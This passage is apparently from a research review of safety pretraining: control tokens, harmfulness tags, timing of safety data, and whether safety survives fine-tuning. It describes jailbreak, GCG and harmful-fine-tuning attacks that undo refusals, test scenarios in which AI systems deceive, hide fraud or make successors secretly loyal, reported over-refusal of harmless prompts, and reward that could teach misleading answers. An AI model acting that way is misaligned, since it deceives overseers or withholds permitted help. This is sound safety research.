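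Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to repeat this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Their version, which ended with an unlabelled phase, brought no improvement. Mixing the unlabelled 10% in throughout training did improve results, but only when the test prompts contained five solved examples. A likely reason is that the examples indicate what kind of text the model is reading, as a label would have done.

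The follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, tested more precise labels in the same setup. Its quality scores measure how educational a page is. The coarse version rounds the score to a whole number, which leaves three levels in this dataset. The fine version keeps one decimal place. The last column of the table shows how many tokens a model trained with labels needed to match standard pretraining on 100 billion tokens.

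| Label before the text | Average on nine tasks | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Web address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 | No speed-up |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 80 billion |
| Topic and format, 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 | No speed-up |

Fan and colleagues conclude that labels have to be fine-grained to speed up learning. But the number of possible labels can't be the whole explanation, because the fine quality score helped with only about 30 values, while the 576 combinations of topic and format did not help. Five new tokens that carried no information about the document raised the average to 47.1, so part of the benefit may not come from the content of labels. Even the coarse quality score helped when it was placed after the text, where the model had to predict it, matching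 standard pretraining with 80 billion tokens.

### What this implies for "good" and "bad"

A label with two values is coarser than any in the table, so the simplest prediction is that it won't speed up learning. The results of Korbak and colleagues and the NVIDIA study fit this prediction. In both, models trained with labels performed about as well as ordinary ones.

But labels on every sentence convey more than the comparison suggests. If 5% of sentences are "good", the average information in one label is

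$$-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.95\log_2 0.95\approx 0.29\text{ bits}$$

A document of 100 sentences could therefore carry up to 29 bits in its labels, compared with at most 1.6 bits for one three-level score. The real figure is lower because sentences in the same document tend to get the same label. None of these studies measured learning speed with sentence-level labels, so a small benefit remains possible.

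Coarse labels can also lower test scores. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with coarse quality scores averaged 45.8 when tested with no solved examples and no label, even though 10% of its training text was unlabelled. The model with standard pretraining averaged 46.7. On common-sense questions, the labelled model scored 38.3, compared with 42.3 for the standard model. With five examples in the prompt, the average gap nearly closed, and requesting the top quality score raised the labelled model's average from 46.6 to 47.0. Operators of a labelled model should therefore test it with the label they intend to use.

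The choice of label can change accuracy considerably. Gao and colleagues' model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan. A "good" label could likewise help if approved text also tends to be well informed, but it could hurt if the scorer often rejects frank medical or historical writing.

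The evidence on combining labels is discouraging for developers who want web addresses for speed and safety labels for control. Adding the coarse quality score to the address lowered the five-example average from 47.8 to 46.1. Adding the fine score sped up learning at first, but the final model was no better than one trained without labels. Making the safety label more precise could also backfire, since exact toxicity scores gave the NVIDIA model much weaker control than two fixed values did.

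### From small models to frontier models

The models in Maini and colleagues' study scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and solved at most 8% of the school mathematics problems. Because a benchmark can't show the loss of an ability that a model never had, such scores could stay level even if the method damaged the ability to reason through a long problem.

The 8.3-billion-parameter comparison is the strongest evidence that labels do little harm to capability, because both models scored well above chance on the language tasks and the labelled one scored slightly higher. However, the comparison covers only short questions answered without the label. The results don't show whether the harm grows or shrinks with model size. In the NVIDIA study, sentence labels raised or lowered accuracy depending on the model, even among models of the same size. The separate-input design of Castillo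 and colleagues reduced capability more clearly at 400 million parameters than at 3 billion.

Two possible problems would matter more in a frontier model than in any model tested here. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, some of which succeed, so a loss of diversity that is harmless in short samples could slow later training. Frontier models also write fiction, discuss medicine and look for security flaws, which requires text that a strict scorer marks "bad", so conditioning on the "good" label could make them worse at these tasks. Gao and colleagues did not study how labels interact with training after pretraining, and the usual benchmarks contain few tasks on sensitive subjects. To detect these problems, developers would need to train a labelled and an unlabelled model on the same data, give both the same later training, and compare them on long tasks with the "good" label in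 use.

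## Labels from the start of training or added late

Changing labels added near the end of pretraining would take much less compute than changing labels used throughout, because the developer could start from an existing model and repeat only the last part. Researchers have compared early and late starts for control tokens, for the harmfulness tag and for written text about good conduct, with conflicting results.

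### Switching to labels partway through

Korbak and colleagues took their standard 124-million-parameter models after 50% or 90% of the training tokens and finished training them with objectives that use the scores. The text came in the same order and batches as in the full runs, so a model that switched halfway was trained on the same documents as a model with labels throughout, but without labels for the first half. The researchers retuned the learning rate and batch size for the late runs, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the results.

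The table shows the final scores on personal data, where lower is better.

| Labels used for | Labelled tokens | Items of personal data per character | Characters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of training | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 |
| The last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 |
| The last tenth | 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last of these runs. That is the size of the whole training set, so the correct figure is apparently 330 million.

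On toxicity and code style, too, adding labels late, at either starting point, worked less well than using them throughout training. The gap was larger under adversarial prompts. On personal data, the automated prompt search needed ten rounds to push the model trained with labels throughout to the score that a late-labelled model reached after one.

Even the shorter late run was long for fine-tuning, which made up less than 1% of the tokens for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the finished models, but left it out of the comparison because its results weren't competitive. The experiment therefore compares early labels with late labels, not with the best fine-tuning available today.

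Part of the gap may come from the switch to control tokens. The new tokens disrupted the late models for about the first 100 million tokens of each run, which is 6% of the longer run but 30% of the shorter one. The researchers also restarted the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each update, and a sudden change in that rate can disrupt a trained model.

The late models also saw fewer labels, which is harder to separate from timing. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model's alignment depends closely on how much feedback it gets during training, but the three scores fit that explanation only loosely. Halving the labelled text raised the score by 0.0005, and cutting it by a further factor of five raised the score by the same amount again. If every halving had the same effect, the fivefold cut should have raised the score more than twice as much as the first halving did. A fixed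 penalty for starting late, plus the effect of fewer labels, would produce this pattern, but three scores are too few to establish that explanation.

One could test timing alone by labeling only the first half of the training text for one model and only the second half for another, but Korbak and colleagues didn't train such a pair.

### Safe text first, safety data later

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* tested the recipe of Maini and colleagues with different starting points. The study pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. The safety data consisted of rewritten web pages, refusals and moral education. One series of models was also trained on harmful text marked with the harmfulness tag, and another was trained without tags.

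Until the safety data began, a model saw only text that the scorer had rated safe. The late models therefore did not have to unlearn imitating insults and private data, unlike those in Korbak and colleagues' 2023 study, which had spent half or more of their training learning to imitate such text.

The next table shows how the 600 billion tokens were divided, with each model's average score on general benchmarks.

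| Start of the safety data | Safe text only | Text with safety data mixed in | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| Never | 600 billion | None | 36.1% |

The benchmark scores differ by at most 1.6 points, and the model trained on safety data from the earliest point scored highest, so there is no sign that introducing this data early hinders general learning.

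The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated its answers. The researchers measured attack success right after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. With SafeBeam, which drops continuations that the model predicts will be followed by a harmfulness tag, using safety data from the beginning gave the lowest attack success rates at all three stages. With ordinary sampling, introducing it 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining worked best for the base and instruction-tuned models. Among the base models, the one that never saw safety data was the least safe.

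The paper is inconsistent about which start is best for ordinary sampling after the mathematics fine-tuning, the stage where timing mattered most. The best start is given as 0% or 20% in the chart's caption, roughly 20% in the results section, and 20% or 60% in that section's summary. Only 20% fits all three. The error bars can't show which start is best, because they cover repeated sampling from the same model and not repeated pretraining. Each pretraining run used 32 GPUs for most of a week.

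An early start may have helped SafeBeam only because the model trained on more safety data. SafeBeam works only as well as the model predicts the tag, and a model that starts 60% of the way through training gets 40% as much training on the tag as one that starts at the beginning. The researchers acknowledge that their models saw different amounts of safety data.

The same imbalance makes the results with ordinary sampling more informative. Models that started at 20% or 60% had less safety data than those that started at 0% but often did better, so more safety data can't explain their advantage. The researchers suggest that a model benefits from training on general, safe text before text on harmful subjects. For the series with tags, another possible explanation is that models that started later also saw a smaller amount of harmful text in its original wording. Ordinary sampling doesn't use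 the tags, so the extra harmful text seen by models that started earlier may do some damage without the benefit of steering.

SafeBeam gave a different result against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes a particular model comply when someone adds it to a harmful request. The search ran for 500 steps and tried to make each model begin its answer with "Sure". With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these strings significantly better than those that started at 0%. The starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling. The researchers call the result surprising and don't explain it. Because these strings are a harder test than plain harmful requests, the result is a reason to be careful with the rule that tags should come as early as possible.

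### Early tags and the model's internal activity

The researchers also checked whether timing affected the models' internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe web text from unsafe text using the activity of the last layer at the last token. The training data had 500 examples of each kind. Earlier starts made the two kinds of text slightly easier to separate in models without tags and clearly easier in models with them. Separation was best in models trained with tags from the start. The trend was similar in the first layer and a middle layer, but the separation was weaker.

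The effect of the tags on the last layer is less remarkable than it may appear. A language model calculates the probability of each token v from the last layer's activity h, a list of numbers, using a fixed list of weights w<sub>v</sub> for that token:

$$P(v\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_v\cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{w_u\cdot h}}$$

A model that predicts the harmfulness tag well must therefore have a large w<sub>tag</sub>·h in unsafe text and a small one in safe text. A linear probe calculates the same kind of weighted sum, so it could do well by copying the tag's weights. Better separation in the last layer is then mostly a sign that the model has learned to predict the tag, and doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. Tag prediction can't explain the slight improvement in models without tags, so that improvement is better evidence that early safety data changes how a model represents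 harmful text.

Adding labels earlier in training did little to increase refusals. On ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, models that started earlier complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful. The researchers separately counted SafeBeam answers that stopped because the model produced the tag. An operator could replace these answers with a standard refusal.

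### The same reflections early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compares adding equal amounts of safety text at different points in training, though the text consists of written comments rather than labels. The researchers gave a language model the beginning of each document and a constitution (a written list of values). The model wrote a short first-person comment on the text, citing articles of the constitution where they applied. The comments averaged 53 tokens, and the researchers inserted each one at a random point in its document, right after a special token.

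They also prevented the model from using the reflection as context when predicting the rest of the document, so a reflection can't steer the text around it as a "good" token does. The model learns to write in the voice of the reflections whenever the special token appears. In later fine-tuning, the same token opens each of the assistant's answers, so it prompts the model to answer in that voice, much as the "good" token prompts it to write approved text.

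About 10% of the documents received a reflection. These were all the documents that Maini and colleagues' classifier rated 3 or higher for harm, plus an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text. The classifier flagged far too much. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate 975 documents with the top score of 5, it confirmed that score for 2.7% and rated 61% as safe or nearly safe. Documents the classifier wrongly flagged were typically domain registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Tagging such pages as harmful would teach the model a false association. Classifier errors matter less for reflections, because the model that writes them reads the page and can assess its content.

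The main comparison used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another was trained on them only in midtraining, the last 10% of training, when the annotated documents were repeated as context. A third was trained on each reflection twice, once in each phase. The first two models were trained to predict exactly the same tokens, so comparing them avoids the difference in token count that complicates the other comparisons. All models were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations.

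Reflections added from the start of training gave the best results on questions about the constitution, where only one of four possible actions complied with it. Reflections added during midtraining had very little effect. The researchers also tested the models on moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. Hiding them counts as the risky choice because it is deceptive. Models of this size often hedge when they write freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each option.

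The table shows how many percentage points better the early-only model did than the midtraining-only model.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Harder constitution questions | about 7 | 14 |

The larger model scored 18 points higher on the dilemmas with early reflections than with standard pretraining, and midtraining reflections did no better than having none. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice as their top values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

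The wider gap at the larger size suggests that small experiments can understate the value of using labels from the start of training. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, which differ in both parameters and data, and the gap stayed about the same on the full set of constitution questions. The researchers also caution that their results come from one configuration of data, architecture and random seed.

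The pattern was different for jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Across eight sets of attacks, every model trained with reflections did better than the standard and filtered models, but reflections added in midtraining worked at least as well as early ones. The researchers suspect that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that fine-tuning teaches. A developer who cares only about harmful requests would have little reason to add reflections early.

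### What the equal amounts leave open

The midtraining-only model differed from the early one in more than timing. It was trained to predict only the reflections, not the documents around them, because it had already learned from those documents. The early model learned each document and its reflection together. In a separate test at the smaller size, the researchers kept the reflections throughout training but did not train the model on the text of harmful documents. The score on the constitution questions was then nearly as low as with standard pretraining. This suggests that some of the gap between early and late training may come from learning documents and reflections together, although the comparison is inexact because the model in this test never learned from the harmful documents.

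The wording of the reflections mattered too. Comments in the third person and plain summaries also left the constitution score close to that of standard pretraining. Reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents worked less well than reflections on both. These variants refused between 13.6% and 17.2% of harmless prompts. For comparison, the researchers tested the finished model from Maini and colleagues, which complied with fewer harmful requests but refused 33.2% of the harmless ones. That is a larger loss of helpfulness than one would expect from Maini and colleagues' own test.

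An early start also helped only if fine-tuning continued in the same voice. The researchers wrote the fine-tuning answers with the same model and constitution as the reflections. When they used the original answers from public datasets instead, the early model lost its special advantage on the dilemmas. Using the same special token in pretraining and in front of the fine-tuning answers mattered much less, which weakens the analogy with a control token.

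The early model did retain something from pretraining, though. In another experiment, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a chosen article of the constitution. The early model still cited such articles 21% as often as it did with full fine-tuning, while the standard model never cited them. Varying the share of safety conversations in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60% barely affected the results on values. Jailbreak resistance improved sharply when the data included any safety conversations, then levelled off as their share grew.

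The values also held up better than the refusals when the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. The early models kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas, although every model got worse on both. Direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and training on reflections from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

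The researchers got a similar result when they attacked the models' internal activity by removing the direction that drives refusal. All the models began to comply with harmful requests, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. One explanation is that training a model to represent harm more clearly also makes it easier for an attacker to find and remove that representation. The early models still did best on values.

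### When midtraining was enough

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found less need for an early start. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and added invented articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems face a dangerous choice and act well. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios, and measured the misalignment rate as the share of bad choices.

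One model was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread over all of its training. Another was trained on 500 million, only in midtraining. A further version was trained on them after midtraining, in one billion extra tokens split evenly between the invented documents and repeated midtraining data.

Before fine-tuning, documents added later in training had a larger effect. After fine-tuning, the misalignment rate was 13.2% with documents throughout training and 15.2% with documents added after midtraining. Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone gives most of the benefit, with about a tenth of the invented text. The two-point difference is small compared with the 25-point difference between documents throughout and no documents in their main comparison. It also comes from single training runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

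Adding the documents late also reduced capability less than including them throughout. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49% without the documents, 47% with documents in midtraining or afterwards, and 45% with documents throughout. Tice and colleagues think differences in the order of the training data may partly explain these gaps.

Documents about AI systems behaving badly also had a larger effect on base models when they were added late in training. A developer who relies on midtraining for safety therefore has to screen the midtraining data with particular care.

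### Why the results differ

Scale doesn't explain the disagreement. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the advantage of an early start grew with the training budget, but Tice and colleagues' models depended on an early start much less, despite having more than twice as many parameters and slightly more training tokens.

The added text is a more likely reason. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents from the questions in the main part of their test, with about 2,800 documents for each question. Each document describes an AI system in much the same situation and gives the right choice, and a model can evidently learn something that direct late in training. A reflection on a web page about another topic teaches the same kind of value far less directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because many reflections cite the constitution by article, and midtraining reflections still hardly helped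 with questions about it.

The learning rate may also have contributed. Tice and colleagues reset it at the start of midtraining, whereas in the study of reflections it only fell toward zero during that phase. A higher rate would give text seen late in training more influence.

The value of an early start also depends on what the test measures. Refusing recognisably harmful requests is a fairly narrow habit that fine-tuning also teaches, and safety data added late or moderately late was often enough to produce it. The strongest evidence for starting early comes from tests of choices in unfamiliar situations, where the model can't rely on a familiar kind of request.

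Only the 2023 control tokens and the harmfulness tag provide direct evidence about labels in the strict sense. When used at inference, both usually worked best if they had been present from the start of training, although GCG attacks were an exception for the tag. But starting earlier also meant labelling more text, so the evidence supports labelling all of pretraining more strongly than it supports early timing itself. A developer training a new model should label as much text as the budget allows. A developer who adds labels to a model already pretrained on ordinary web text, as in Korbak and colleagues' late runs, should expect weaker control than labelling throughout would have given.

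Labelling a small random share of the text from the beginning and all of it in midtraining might take fewer resources. The model would then learn the control tokens long before they became common, which should avoid the disturbance of adding them late. Sparse labels worked well in the NVIDIA study's 1.3-billion-parameter models, but none of these studies combined them with full labelling at the end.

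## Whether the effect survives later fine-tuning

A model's safety can fail at several points after pretraining. Developers first use ordinary post-training to teach the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A customer may then fine-tune the finished model on harmless data for their own task (benign fine-tuning). Someone who wants harmful answers can fine-tune it on harmful examples. The line between benign and harmful fine-tuning isn't sharp. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists attacks that encode harmful requests and answers so that each training example looks innocent. It also cites evidence that harmless examples weaken safety more when their effect on the model resembles that of harmful data.

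Most of the evidence comes from studies introduced in earlier sections. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, retested the finished model that Maini and colleagues released. The table shows the fine-tuning each study ran before measuring the result.

| Study | Ordinary post-training | Benign fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Instruction tuning with safety examples | School mathematics | – |
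| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | The same | School mathematics | – |
| Shang and colleagues | The same | School mathematics | Harmful answers mixed into the mathematics |
| Tice and colleagues | Instruction and preference tuning | Harmless further training | Narrowly unsafe data |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Instruction tuning | Chemistry teaching | – |
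| Castillo and colleagues | Instruction tuning | – | – |
| *Deep Ignorance* | – | Wikipedia text | Documents on the removed biology |

Korbak and colleagues trained the 2023 models that give the cleanest evidence about labels, but they fine-tuned those models only to measure capability, so they have no results to include here. Nobody in this group of studies has tested whether the effect survives benign or harmful fine-tuning in a model whose only unusual feature was "good" and "bad" control tokens.

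### After school mathematics

Maini and colleagues instruction-tuned all their models on general conversations and two public safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They included the safety data so that the models with standard pretraining would also receive normal safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured attack success on four public collections of harmful requests.

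Right after safety tuning, all the models had attack success rates near zero, so tests at that point would have shown no benefit from safety pretraining. After later fine-tuning on mathematics, the standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the full safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies a starting rate near 10% rather than near zero. The size of the increase is therefore unclear, but the gap between the final rates is large.

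The rewritten data accounts for most of that gap, and tags and SafeBeam together account for at most 12 points. Part of those 12 points may come from the instruction tuning, where Maini and colleagues report that tagged harmful answers made up 10% of the data. Because the model was trained to use the tag shortly before the mathematics fine-tuning, the test doesn't show how long an association learned only in pretraining would last.

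SafeBeam may also withstand this kind of fine-tuning unusually well. Mathematics problems contain no harmfulness tags, so training on them should make the tag less likely everywhere. Suppose it lowers the tag's score by the same amount b in every context. The tag's odds are then multiplied by e<sup>−b</sup>. With b = 2, the tag's probability drops from 3% to 0.42% for a dangerous continuation and from 0.2% to 0.03% for a harmless one. The two continuations keep the same ranking, which is all SafeBeam uses. A system that stopped whenever the model produced the tag would miss most of what it used to catch. Real fine-tuning won't lower the score so evenly, but a tag can evidently weaken a lot before SafeBeam stops working.

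*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports that early safety data helped even under ordinary sampling after the same mathematics training, so special decoding can't explain all of the protection.

### Tags in pretraining against tags in instruction tuning

Adding the tag only during instruction tuning would take far less compute than pretraining with it. Maini and colleagues tried this and found an attack success rate of about 30% after fine-tuning on mathematics, almost four times the rate when the tag was used in pretraining. They conclude that a model keeps unsafe behavior it learned in pretraining, even if fine-tuning teaches it to recognise that behavior.

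The comparison is less direct than it sounds. The model with late tags had standard pretraining. The model with early tags seems to be the full safety-pretrained one, since its rate is the same, and that model had also learned from the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. Arranging the four rates by pretraining data gives a fairer picture:

| Pretraining data | No tags | With tags |
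|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.8% | About 30% (tags in instruction tuning only) |
| With rewritten text, refusals and moral education | 20.0% | About 8% (tags in both stages) |

Late tags cut the odds of a harmful answer by about 32%, and early tags cut them by about 65%. If late tags cut the odds by the same proportion for the model with better data, its rate of harmful answers would be about 14%. Tagging from the start would then lower the rate by roughly 6 percentage points more than late tagging, much less than the 22 points between the two published rates. Maini and colleagues also don't say whether both models used SafeBeam. Training a model on the safety data and tagging it only in instruction tuning would measure the benefit of early tagging directly, and would need no new pretraining run because the untagged model already exists.

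### A retest with ordinary decoding

Shang and colleagues tested the released model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They compared it with SmolLM2-1.7B, the ordinary open model with the same architecture, after giving that model the same kind of instruction tuning. They then fine-tuned both models for one pass over the mathematics problems. The attack success rates in the table are averages over four collections of harmful requests. They measured the capability scores before the mathematics fine-tuning.

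| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained | 0.16% | 0.80% | 26.6% | 5.3% |
| SmolLM2 | 2.58% | 14.16% | 49.6% | 31.8% |

A different group found that the safety-pretrained model stayed safe without SafeBeam. Both models did better than their counterparts in the original study, perhaps because the fine-tuning was gentler or because greedy decoding avoids unlikely continuations. Shang and colleagues describe the model's safety training as rewritten pages, refusals and moral education, and don't mention tags, so the retest supports the training method as a whole rather than the tags in particular.

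Most of the difference in capability must have a cause other than the safety measures, because the model that Maini and colleagues trained on raw web text without any such measures scored only 27.4% on MMLU and 7.0% on the mathematics. The cause is presumably that the released SmolLM2 had much more training, although Shang and colleagues treat the difference as a large sacrifice for safety. The difference also makes the safety comparison harder to interpret, because the classifier that judged the answers checks whether a harmful task was carried out, and a weak model may fail at the task without refusing it.

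School mathematics is also only one benign dataset. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, fine-tuning on chemistry teaching, which is closer to dangerous subjects, undid far more of the refusals, even though pretraining had included safety text. Because benign data varies so widely, a developer should test a model by fine-tuning it on the kind of data its customers are likely to use.

### Training on harmful answers

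For a harder test, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They kept the total number of examples fixed and tested the models on 500 other harmful questions from the same dataset.

| Model | Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0% | 38.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 10% | 57.4% |
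| Safety-pretrained | 20% | 23.2% |
| Safety-pretrained | 40% | 40.8% |

When one in five fine-tuning examples was harmful, the safety-pretrained model was still safer than the ordinary model fine-tuned on mathematics alone. When two in five were harmful, it was no longer safer than that baseline. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 3,000 harmful answers were enough to undo much of what the model had learned from several hundred billion tokens of pretraining. Safety pretraining increases the amount of harmful data an attacker needs, but that amount is still small.

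Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI systems did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which harmful training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Among these studies, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed the strongest resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

### Stories about well-behaved AI systems

The largest test of whether pretraining affects a model's behavior after ordinary post-training used no labels. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model told to act as an AI assistant draws on what it has read about AI systems, much of it fiction and warnings about AI deceiving people or resisting shutdown. They compared four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data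 plus invented documents, about 1% of the tokens, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

The test has 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 so they could see whether the effect would carry over to them. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

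| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The gap remained after all four models went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained earlier on text about good behavior.

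Post-training slightly worsened the best model, whose rate rose from 9.2% to 13.2% in the comparison of starting points. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject. The safety conversations dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for toxic text, while the pretraining documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at the same risks as the documents might have preserved or even strengthened the effect, but it might also have brought the ordinary model closer to the best one.

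With two options, a model that guesses makes the bad choice half the time, and so does one that always picks the first option, because the researchers presented every scenario in both orders. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore close to chance, and part of the improvement to 9% may come from learning what the question is about. The choice also shows which action the model predicts an AI assistant would take, which is not the same as what the model would do over a long task with real tools.

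Documents that matched the test more closely also worked better. In a side experiment, the researchers added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and these did much worse than the documents about specific dangerous choices. The study makes it more believable that pretraining can lastingly influence a model's behavior, but it provides no evidence that a model will still obey a control token after post-training.

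### The argument that models drift back

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the attack success rates of Maini and colleagues' two models seem to have returned most of the way to their base-model levels of 44% and 11%. The comparison is rough because the base-model rates come from a different test.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and offer a theory of it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they treat training as compressing several datasets with one limited model. Let D<sub>P</sub> be the pretraining data, D<sub>A</sub> the much smaller dataset that teaches good conduct, and D<sub>F</sub> a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data. Write γ<sub>P</sub> and γ<sub>A</sub> for how badly the model compresses the first two. Their theorem states that

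$$\frac{d\gamma_A}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_P}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_P|}{|D_A|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_F|}{|D_A|}$$

As the later data grows, the model gets worse at both the pretraining data and the good-conduct data, but it gets worse at the good-conduct data k times as fast, up to a constant factor, where k is the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. For Olmo 3, with about 6.08 trillion tokens before fine-tuning and 45 billion after, k is about 135. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

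On this account, a developer who wants good conduct to last should build it into the large pretraining dataset, as conditional pretraining does. The link between the "good" token and acceptable text then runs through the whole corpus, so a drift back toward pretraining would restore it. But the corpus also contains the "bad" text, so a model that drifts back is safe only if the software still supplies the "good" token.

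The experiments support the theory only in part. In one set, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during fine-tuning. For each pair of versions, they trained the earlier one on the later one's answers, and vice versa. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. A lower loss may also just mean the earlier version's answers were easier to predict.

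In a more persuasive set of experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe after the unsafe examples. Performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If this pattern holds at larger scale, safety training added late to frontier models could be easier to undo. However, unsafe examples push a model toward unsafe answers directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data. Ji and colleagues also note that they did not test elasticity, their term for a model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour, over the full course of pretraining and alignment.

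Shang and colleagues provide better evidence about harmless data. They applied unlearning, a late treatment meant to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, to a 7-billion-parameter model, which then scored 28.1% on a biology test. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, its score rose to 36.3%. Mathematics problems teach no biology, so the knowledge must have survived from pretraining. The score of the model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had never been trained on the dangerous material, rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%.

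Several results are hard to fit into a theory based on the amount of data:

- Tice and colleagues found that the model with documents about bad AI behavior throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary model after post-training. Without a special system prompt, it chose the bad action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. A model that had seen a tenth as many of these documents, all in midtraining, chose it 45% of the time. If sheer volume decided the outcome, the order would be reversed.
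- Shang and colleagues passed some of the safety-pretrained model's resistance on to SmolLM2 without repeating its pretraining. SmolLM2 wrote answers to prompts from the safety data, and the safety-pretrained model corrected its next-token probabilities at every step. After the mathematics, attack success was 5.2%, compared with 14.2% after normal safety tuning. When SmolLM2 learned from the safety-pretrained model's own answers instead, the rate was 15.5%, even though the prompts were the same.
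- About 3,000 harmful answers did great damage to the safety-pretrained model, although they were a minute fraction of everything it had read.

The harmful answers show a weakness in the theorem, which describes a model fitted to all the data at once. In practice, models train on examples in sequence, and recent ones can affect the model far out of proportion to their number. The theory gives reason to expect some drift toward pretraining habits, but it isn't a reliable way to predict how much.

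Harmless data may also do damage simply because every answer in a mathematics dataset complies with the request, which may teach the model to comply with everything. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on elasticity but attributes the danger to particular examples, those whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said. To distinguish drift back to pretrained behavior from learned compliance, researchers could pretrain models to behave differently, fine-tune them until they behave alike, and then train them all on the same neutral text. Elasticity predicts that each model would return to its own original behavior. If they all change in the same way instead, the later data is causing the change.

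### Reinforcement learning and changed labels

None of these studies tests whether the effects of safety pretraining or labels survive long reinforcement learning, which is now standard for frontier models. Tice and colleagues list this as a gap in their work, along with training for long reasoning. Reinforcement learning could also change the behavior that a control token produces. If the "good" token precedes every answer and misleading answers earn more reward than honest ones, the model will gradually learn to give misleading answers after that token.

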